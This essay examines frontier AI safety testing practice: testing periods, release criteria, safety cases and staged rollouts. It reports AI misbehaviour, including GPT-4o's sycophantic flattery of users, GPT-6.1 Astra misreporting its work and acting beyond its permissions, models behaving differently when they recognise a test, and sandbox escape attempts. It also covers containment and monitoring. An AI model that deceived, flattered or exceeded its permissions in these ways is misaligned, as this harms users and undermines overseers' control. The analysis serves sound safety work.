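A minimum testing period stops a company from shortening tests to meet a launch date. If the period is 20 days, a product manager gains nothing by asking testers to hurry, and testers who finish early can follow up odd results. But the company can still weaken the testing by assigning only two people to it, or by giving them the model on the first day and the software they need on the fifteenth. It can call a new model a minor update that the rule doesn't cover. It can also begin the period with an early checkpoint and then release a later one that has had far less testing.

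*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes a version that is harder to evade. The developer would give an outside auditor a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of its exact weights. Staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90. A developer that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

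Under this proposal, the developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought developers would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. However, any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. If testers find a fault on day 18 and engineers correct it, the corrected model has to start again from day one. The developer could count the time already spent on a similar checkpoint, but then someone has to judge what is similar enough.

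A fixed list of tests stops staff from forgetting a test or dropping an inconvenient one. It also makes models easier to compare, and testing can end early when the results are clear. But staff in a hurry can still complete the list by running each test fewer times, using weaker prompts, withholding tools the model will have after release, or reusing a result from an older model. Even an honestly completed list can miss new hazards, as OpenAI's tests did with its long-running model.

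Testing until a named person is satisfied handles surprises best, because that person can ask for another week or an unplanned test. Anthropic's recent delays come close to this approach. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. The company had also limited staff use of one model while testing continued. Such a delay can last as long as the problem does, but the person in charge can also end it at any time. Executives can choose someone agreeable for that role or control which results that person sees.

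### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and speech, in May 2024. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed its safety testing into one week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people familiar with the matter said that safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new procedure for testing catastrophic risks to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

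OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Ayag, writing for the news site Rappler, reported that OpenAI had arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready to run tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that staff had completed all of them, but on a compressed schedule. The team member also said that OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

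These accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could have completed its list of tests and still left staff too little time to investigate what they found. The party suggests that executives expected a good result, though it doesn't prove that they would have ignored a bad one. OpenAI also postponed GPT-4o's voice features for further safety testing.

GPT-4o also received testing outside the single week. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's list of published testing times, reports that outside red-teamers had access to successive versions from early March, about two and a half months before the launch. An AI model did the research for the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors.

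### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Eleven months after GPT-4o's release, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's testers had days to assess its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A person testing the models at the time called the shorter testing time reckless and said more capable models required more caution.

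The report also described two ways that OpenAI's tests fell short of fully testing the model that customers would get. OpenAI had promised to check whether fine-tuning could make its models more useful for misuse such as developing biological weapons. It had done so only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. For example, the safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o instead. OpenAI had also tested checkpoints that it later trained further, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

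OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

A developer can easily test the claim about checkpoints by rerunning a quick, automated part of the tests on the final model and comparing the results with the checkpoint's. If the results differ, staff should repeat the slower tests too. Publishing this comparison would have been more convincing than OpenAI's assurance.

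The contrast between months and days is less clear. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch, but miclchen found no figure for how long the experts had access to the model. For o3, released in April 2025, METR's work lasted 15 days according to OpenAI and three weeks according to METR. Some testers may well have had only a few days while others had longer.

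### Testing times in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, and its American counterpart had a week. Apollo Research received one checkpoint 12 days before the launch and a second one two days later, but declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. In April, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio spent eight days on two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

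These testing periods are short even by recent standards. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three weeks evaluating it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

These figures from miclchen's list concern outside testers, and many developers don't disclose how long outsiders had. A company's own staff usually get the model earlier and may test it for much longer. Still, if an organisation that specialises in studying deceptive behaviour in models cannot design its experiments before launch, the company doesn't get the independent view it asked for.

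### How many runs fit in a week

Whether a week of testing is enough depends largely on how rare the failure is. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 runs, where a run is one attempt at a task. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, testers need to reduce that chance to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* runs, or 30,000 in this case.

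If each run takes 8 hours and the developer can do 500 at once, it completes 1,500 runs a day and needs 20 days. One week allows 10,500 runs, which gives a chance of about 65%. The table gives the chance for other testing periods, and for a failure ten times rarer.

| Days of continuous testing | Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
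| 3 | 4,500 | 36% | 4% |
| 7 | 10,500 | 65% | 10% |
| 14 | 21,000 | 88% | 19% |
| 20 | 30,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 28 | 42,000 | 99% | 34% |
| 90 | 135,000 | over 99% | 74% |

Rare failures matter because customers use models so heavily. If a released model completes a million tasks a day and fails on one in 10,000, it fails 100 times a day. After 30,000 test runs without a failure, staff can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, but they cannot conclude that the model never fails.

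The calculation also optimistically assumes that someone recognises every failure. If staff or their software notice only half, the developer needs about 60,000 runs and 40 days. It is also optimistic in assuming that the model behaves the same way when it can tell that it is in a test, and that the test tasks resemble real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much outside the specific settings researchers tested.

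Finding a fault also makes testing longer. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle in which developers test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding on a release. If the first 20 days of testing uncover a one-in-10,000 failure, developers need time to make a fix and then another 20 days to show that it worked. A schedule with time for only one round of tests is therefore too short if that round finds a fault that needs fixing.

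### What automation can shorten

More computing power can shorten testing that consists of separate runs. The developer in this example would finish in a week with 1,500 runs at once instead of 500. Software can also score answers, compare a new version with the old one, and repeat known tests every night during training, so fewer problems are left for the final weeks.

OpenAI has also used automation to make tests more realistic. Its deployment simulation method takes past conversations and has a candidate model respond to them. The company reports that this improved its estimates of how often unwanted behaviour would occur, revealed new kinds of misbehaviour before release and made it harder for models to tell that they were in a test. It has extended the method to tasks where a model uses tools. But the conversations come from users of an earlier model. If the new model can work alone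 for a week and the old one could not, few of those conversations will resemble what people will ask the new model to do.

Some work takes a minimum amount of time, however many machines the company has. If a fault appears only after a model has worked on a task for ten days, a three-day test can't reveal it. A study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work has to last as long as that work. Experts also need time to design a test for a new ability, as Apollo's refusal showed.

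People also need to read some of the results. If monitoring software flags 1% of 30,000 runs, staff have 300 transcripts to examine. At half an hour each, that is 150 hours, or about a week's work for four people. If a company buys three times as much computing power without adding readers, the runs will finish sooner but the reading will take just as long.

A developer can combine the three approaches to cover some of their weaknesses. It could set a minimum period that starts when testers have both a near-final checkpoint and working tools. It could list each test with the number of runs required. A named person could extend the period but not shorten it. If the model changes during testing, staff would rerun the quick tests on the new version, and that person would decide which slower ones to repeat. Under this arrangement, OpenAI could still have released GPT-4o in May 2024, but only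 if testing had started earlier.

### Testing before staff use the model

A testing period just before public release comes too late to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face breach. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already recommended testing for dangerous capabilities earlier in development.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only the public release might even make things worse. Anthropic began using its Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. During such a gap, the company can use the model to build a more capable one while outsiders know little about what it can do. The post therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

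The argument is strongest for models that can do much of the research on their successors, and weaker when the risk is misuse. A company can stop an employee from using a model to plan an attack much more easily than a stranger, and the post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. A developer can address both risks by running separate tests before internal use and before public release, since different people will have access to the model at each stage and will use it for different things.

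Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or letting staff use it, and to have government agencies or licensed organisations carry out mandatory tests. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the proposals would let regulators block internal use as well as release. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports required testing but doubts that it will have much effect, since the major developers already test their models before release.

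### Anthropic's 14-day wait

These proposals come from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November. It also calls for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Anthropic adopted its own limit at the same time, and separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

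For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for alignment, security and other safety work, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The ban is narrower than annawang's proposal, which would allow only safety testing. Anthropic can also keep using older models for capability research.

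Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, he thinks that models cannot yet build their successors without human help but may be able to soon, and that a waiting period could stop the process from "accelerating out of control". METR's researchers, who spent August to October inside Anthropic, estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

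The length of the wait limits how often this cycle can repeat. Even if training took no time, a company that waited 14 days before using each model to build the next could complete at most 26 cycles a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. In practice, training takes far longer than 14 days, so a 14-day wait has little effect on the number of cycles today. It would matter most if development became much faster.

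A longer wait also means losing more research. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, a company that waits 14 days to use it loses just under three days' worth of research at the old pace. With a 90-day wait, it loses 18 days' worth. Reuters saw the difference between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's proposal as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. A legal requirement would reduce that pressure by making Anthropic's American competitors wait as well. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

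There is also a practical reason to allow 60 to 90 days. In the earlier example, 14 days gave an 88% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure but left no time to correct it. In 60 days, the developer could complete one full round of tests, spend up to 20 days on repairs and complete another round.

Anthropic's rule leaves the company to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Some research improves both safety and capability. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful for building its successor. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking that the company observes the 14-day wait, or publishing a log of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic could answer much of this objection by having its servers reject capability projects' requests to the new model until the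 wait ends, and by letting the outside evaluators who already work inside the company inspect the logs. The evaluators would also need to see requests from safety projects, since a team that wanted to avoid the wait would probably describe its work as safety research.

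## Deciding whether a model is fit to release

When testing ends, whether after 3 days or 60, the developer has to decide if the results are good enough to release the model. It can set pass marks before testing starts, ask experts to weigh all the evidence afterwards, or have the team that wants the release write a safety case, which reviewers then try to refute. OpenAI uses elements of all three.

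Suppose a developer wants to release a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself. In testing, the agent sometimes did things the user had not authorised.

### Pass marks fixed in advance

A developer might decide in March that an agent may exceed its permissions in no more than 2% of test tasks, then test the agent in May. Because the developer sets the limit before knowing the result, it can't choose a limit to suit the result, and anyone with the records can later check whether the company kept to it. The decision record is a short list of the test, the exact model version, the limit and the date it was set, the number of tasks, the score, and any earlier attempts.

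Earlier attempts matter because a model can pass by luck. If an agent exceeds its permissions in 2.4% of tasks on average, it will still score 2% or lower about one time in four on a test of 1,000 tasks. A team that can make a trivial change and try again has a better than even chance of passing within three attempts. The developer can prevent this by pooling the results of all attempts.

Pass marks typically fail when a model has a fault that nobody set a mark for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria suit the risk of a model helping with biological weapons, but they fit poorly with harm that builds up over many conversations, such as a chatbot gradually encouraging someone's delusions, so a company needs other marks for that.

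### Expert judgement on all the evidence

Experts can respond to things nobody anticipated, as OpenAI's staff did with the company's long-running model. They can also see when a good score is misleading, for example if the coding agent exceeded its permissions in only 1% of tasks because the tasks gave it few chances to do so.

Experts can drift towards the answer their company wants without being dishonest, because the evidence usually conflicts and they have to decide which parts matter most. A favourable number also tends to carry more weight than a tester's unfavourable impression, since the number is easy to present and the tester often can't explain what is wrong.

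A good record makes this drift easier to spot. It contains the view each expert wrote down before the meeting, the evidence on both sides, why one side prevailed, and any dissent. For the coding agent, it might show that four of the five experts thought the unauthorised actions were harmless, while the fifth thought the agent had hidden them from users. It might also show that the head of safety approved the release because the product asks for confirmation before deleting anything. The record should also include what would prove the decision wrong, such as a user reporting a deletion they never confirmed.

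### A safety case that reviewers try to refute

A team writing a safety case has to start from the assumption that its system is unsafe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The developer has to explain why its test results mean that the system is safe enough, not just list the tests.

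Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in 10 million per year. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm, and supports this with capability tests, reports from outside red-teamers, and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release with better tools. The scope includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and software. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

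The main strength of a safety case is that reviewers can challenge its assumptions. The coding agent's team might argue that the agent cannot do serious damage because every destructive command needs the user's confirmation. A reviewer could look for a destructive command that doesn't require confirmation, or show that users click "yes" without reading. When a developer relies on a pass mark instead, staff can go for years without asking why 2% is safe. Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to justify the developer's thresholds as well as show that the model stays below them.

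The record contains the case, each attempt to refute it, the team's answers, the conditions under which the case lapses, and the names of the people who accepted it.

A safety case typically fails by being persuasive but wrong, so that reviewers follow its argument and overlook a hazard its writers left out. Safety cases emerged in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question fixed design rules. Critics have since argued that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write or review. According to Buhl and colleagues, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

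### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the company's focus on short-term user feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin". He preferred *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, which also described how staff had reviewed the update and why the company had launched it.

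OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. It scores the model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

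OpenAI's automated tests of the combined update generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update.

OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in its release process, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used them mainly to track progress.

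Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

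The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Whether a stricter rule would have helped

A rule that every update must pass every existing test would not have stopped this one, because its results on those tests looked good. More freedom to use judgement might not have helped either, since OpenAI's decision-makers were already free to act on the testers' doubts and chose to launch.

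Two narrower rules would have had a better chance of working. A company could require a launch-blocking test for every behaviour that its own standards discourage. Anyone comparing OpenAI's tests with the Model Spec would then have noticed that none covered sycophancy. A company could also require that when an experienced tester thinks something is wrong, the release waits until someone has found out what. This rule sets the response in advance but leaves the diagnosis to experts.

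A rule of waiting when testers raise doubts might not slow releases much. Suppose testers raise doubts about 60% of updates with a serious behavioural fault and 15% of sound ones. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, so at that pace the rule would delay less than one sound update a year. If one update in 20 has a serious fault, testers' doubts about an update raise the chance that it has one from 5% to about 17%.

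The good A/B test was weak evidence against the testers' doubts, because people often enjoy flattery. Suppose 90% of sound updates do well with users but only 30% of faulty ones do. A good result then lowers the chance of a fault from 17% to about 7%. But if a flattering update does as well with users as a sound one, the chance that the update is flattering stays at 17%. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings both to train the update and to judge it, so the trial partly measured how well the training had worked, including the part that had gone wrong.

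A safety case might have exposed this weakness. Its writers would have had to claim that the update was good for users because users preferred it, and a reviewer could have asked whether users would also prefer a model that flattered them. But OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, and few companies would write a full safety case for a subtle change in personality. Even a full safety case would have missed the problem if neither its writers nor its reviewers had thought of flattery.

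Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and a bad personality, can block a launch until staff resolve them. It also promised to act on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. This directly addresses the mistake of April 2025, but OpenAI didn't specify how serious a doubt must be to block a launch, so a decision-maker in a hurry can still call it minor.

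That summer, the journalist Kashmir Hill wrote about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling", and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) then reviewed OpenAI's response to sycophancy.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained why in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model had done worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

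The new model was better in other ways. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that it had become more persistent and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain told the *Journal* that it was hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A model that learns to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. A developer that measured only completed tasks would have seen GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement.

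Published accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI and do not name the person or committee that made it. Under the company's written rules, the final decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. On CNBC, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be responsible for making it. Jackson's concern would be more serious if OpenAI had released the model, because outsiders might then never have learned about the poor results.

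OpenAI did not immediately offer a substitute. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old and only partly released. OpenAI planned to investigate why the new model had become worse and to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model. The decision to pause the release was separate from that month's pause in training, which followed an incident with a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

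Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what it had done, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In the published remarks, Jain didn't explain whether this bar was a score OpenAI had fixed in advance or a judgement staff made after seeing the results. Unless the score was fixed in advance, OpenAI could release a later model with similar results because a competitor was further ahead or customers wanted that model more.

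The decision suggests that OpenAI's rule of May 2025 has some force. Deception tests, which OpenAI used mostly to track progress at the time of the GPT-4o update, helped to stop a release 17 months later. But this decision was easier in one respect, because the alignment tests showed the problem. With GPT-4o, the numbers supported a launch and only the testers' impressions counted against it. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would now delay a popular update because a few experienced people felt uneasy.

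### OpenAI's proposal for training

On the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed using safety cases much earlier in development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. As The Indian Express noted, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment. The team would therefore have to show that it can safely continue training the model, which is a narrower claim than that the model is fit for customers.

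Each case covers alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the team explains how it keeps training from rewarding bad behaviour, for example by finding and fixing tasks that a model can score well on by cheating. For containment, the team shows that the sandbox and the systems around it will confine the model. For monitoring, it shows that staff or software will notice known kinds of misbehaviour in time to act.

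According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, the proposal also requires another member of staff to look for flaws in the case, assess the risk independently and write a dissent. The training team must respond to the dissent. The case then goes to a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

The senior leader in charge of the run is responsible for the case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. The board's safety committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims. The company must have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that invalidates the case, such as a new security hole.

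Every research job at OpenAI in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved case, so staff will probably reuse one case for many jobs. This saves time, but someone has to check that each new job falls within that case's scope.

### Cases written to fit a decision

One objection is that a team that has already decided to continue a run will write whatever case lets it continue. The computers are expensive, and the people who know enough to write the case usually want the run to succeed. They can choose favourable evidence and describe the remaining risks reassuringly without lying.

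The written dissent and the vetoes partly answer this objection. A critic assigned to find flaws has a reason to look for evidence the writers left out. But the critic and all three senior reviewers work for OpenAI, and two of the reviewers help lead its research. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all of them. The developer could make it harder to select favourable evidence by having the team state its claims, and the results that would disprove them, before running the tests.

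Outsiders can also try to refute a safety case. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI described the work of its four embedded assessors as "complementing our safety cases". Apollo Research is examining four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer, and one clear counterexample could refute any of them. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

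Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought their access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised earlier.

### Whether the science is good enough

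A more fundamental objection is that nobody yet knows how to write a strong safety case for a very capable model. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are at an early stage and that there are no reliable ways yet to assure the safety of more dangerous systems. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

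In the chatbot example, no practical number of test runs could directly establish that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in 10 million, so the developer has to argue that the model lacks the ability to cause one. That argument gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI has already classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, so it cannot argue that the model is incapable of serious hacking. A developer in this position has to show that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. The second claim is very hard to support if the model behaves well when it recognises a test.

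During training, a developer can rely mainly on containment rather than on the model's alignment. OpenAI does this because it cannot yet fully trust alignment to prevent harm. It thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes. A claim that a sandbox holds can be tested more clearly than a claim about a model's intentions, because an escape would disprove it. Still, OpenAI's containment failed twice in 2026, and containment protects much less once employees start using the model for real work.

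Another reply is that an unconvincing safety case is still useful, because it gives the developer a reason to stop or to attempt something less risky. This is persuasive only if the company is prepared to stop. If its leaders respond to weak science by accepting weaker cases, the paperwork will make them more confident than the evidence justifies. thezvi doubts that even the complete set of guidelines would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but thinks it would be far better than current practice. thezvi also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. Otherwise, OpenAI could cite a clean record in the safety case for a model that had repeatedly tried to escape.

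On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common limits for the whole industry, so that a developer that stopped would lose less ground to competitors. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested setting the benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers could then be required to make their case when a model reached a fixed score, and could not put it off. But perplexity is only a rough guide to danger, since a model can learn to hack during reinforcement learning without getting better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI proposed using it alongside other evaluations.

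## Releasing in stages and rolling back

Even a careful developer tests a model on far fewer conversations than the public will have with it in a day. A staged rollout can limit the damage from problems the tests missed. The developer releases the model to a few people first, then widens access in steps, checking the results before each one. If something goes wrong, it can roll back to the earlier version.

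### From staff to everyone

Software companies have released products in stages for years. LaunchDarkly's *Secret to Google's Engineering Culture* (2015) describes how Google gave new versions of products such as Gmail to its own employees first, over a week, while watching hundreds of measurements. Engineers call an early release to some users a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.

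AI developers usually release a model to staff first, then to trusted testers, then to a small share of users and then to everyone. Staff use the model heavily and describe problems precisely, but they are mostly technical adults doing technical work. Trusted testers, such as security companies, know one field well and can try to misuse the model under contract. A random 1% of users will include teenagers, people in distress and people with bad intentions, and they will ask for things that nobody at the company thought of.

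The table gives an example of what a developer might measure at each step and when it would stop.

| Step | What to measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | How often the model tries to exceed its permissions | Any attempt succeeds |
| Trusted testers | New ways past the safeguards, and what harm each allows | A tester finds a repeatable route to severe misuse |
| 1% of users | Harmful answers in a random sample, reports of severe harm, wrongful refusals | Five reports of severe harm arrive, or a milder fault becomes a fifth more common than in the old version |
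| Everyone | The same, plus harm that builds up over weeks | The same limits |

As with pass marks for tests, the developer should write these limits down before each step begins. It also needs to set a minimum number of conversations for each step, so that a day when hardly anyone used the model doesn't count as a success.

### Comparing the new version with the old

During a canary release, engineers compare users on the new version with a control group still on the old one. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1%. Limiting the traffic protects most users but makes the fault hard to see in the overall figures, so engineers have to track each version separately. Replacing the old version completely and comparing results before and after is riskier, because something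 else may have changed in the meantime. With a chatbot, for example, the start of the school holidays could change what people ask.

Google recommends using at most about a dozen measurements, chosen for how well they indicate problems that users would notice. If the limits are too strict, false alarms become common and staff start to ignore alarms. Google also advises running one canary at a time, since overlapping trials make it hard to tell which change caused a problem.

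In a canary release, the size of the first group of users to get the new version limits what engineers can learn. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, this first phase usually lasts between a few hours and a day. That is long enough to spot a fivefold rise in crashes, but subtler comparisons have to wait until 10% or 50% of users have the new version. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. The figure is self-reported and concerns an app whose failures are relatively easy to detect.

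Software can detect a crash or a slow response, but it can't distinguish a chatbot answer that encourages someone's delusion from a normal one. OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, raised no alarm. An AI developer therefore needs people or a separate model to read a sample of answers from both the old and new versions, with privacy rules that allow this.

### How far a failure spreads

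Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every million conversations, and a 1% rollout reaches 120 million conversations a week. Users report one failure in 20, and the company raises the alarm after five reports. On average, 100 failures happen before the alarm, whether the model is available to 1% of users or to all of them. The company then needs two days to find the cause and restore the old version.

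| Share of users | Failures per day | Time until the alarm | Failures before the alarm | Failures during the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 5.8 days | 100 | 34 | 134 |
| 10% | 171 | 14 hours | 100 | 343 | 443 |
| 100% | 1,714 | 1.4 hours | 100 | 3,429 | 3,529 |

The 1% rollout prevents about 96% of the failures that a full release would cause. The entire benefit comes during the two days the company takes to respond, when about 34 more failures occur at 1% and about 3,400 at full release. If the company could restore the old version in two hours, a full release would cause about 243 failures in total, so fast rollback can replace much of the protection of a small rollout. To reduce the 100 failures that occur before the alarm, the company has to notice a larger share of them. If users reported one failure in five, the alarm would come after 25 failures.

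The small rollout also has to last long enough for reports to arrive. After three days at 1%, there is only about a 12% chance that five reports have arrived, so a company that then released the model to everyone would usually have missed this failure. The chance of five reports rises to 71% after a week and 99% after two weeks.

These figures assume that users report failures immediately. If a harm takes a week to become visible, as it might when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the delay adds about 120 failures at a 1% release and 12,000 at full release. Harms that appear slowly are therefore a strong reason to keep a rollout small for a long time, though companies eager to launch have little patience for this.

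### What a rollback requires

Instead of rolling back, a developer can leave the faulty version running and fix it quickly. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, explains why Google's reliability engineers advise against this. Programmers are likely to make mistakes when they write a fix while managers demand to know when it will be ready. Google has often seen hurried fixes fail to solve the original problem or make it worse. Its teams therefore roll back first and investigate afterwards, even if they only reasonably suspect that the new version is at fault.

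Developers in a hurry to fix an AI model often add a line to the system prompt. This may help while engineers switch the servers back to a version that staff already understand, but it is a poor substitute for switching back.

Hilton's approach works only if rolling back is easy and people trust that it is low-risk. He recommends that a team that hasn't rolled back for a few weeks do so for practice, while the new version is working well. Nobody should treat a request to roll back as an attack on the people who wrote the new version.

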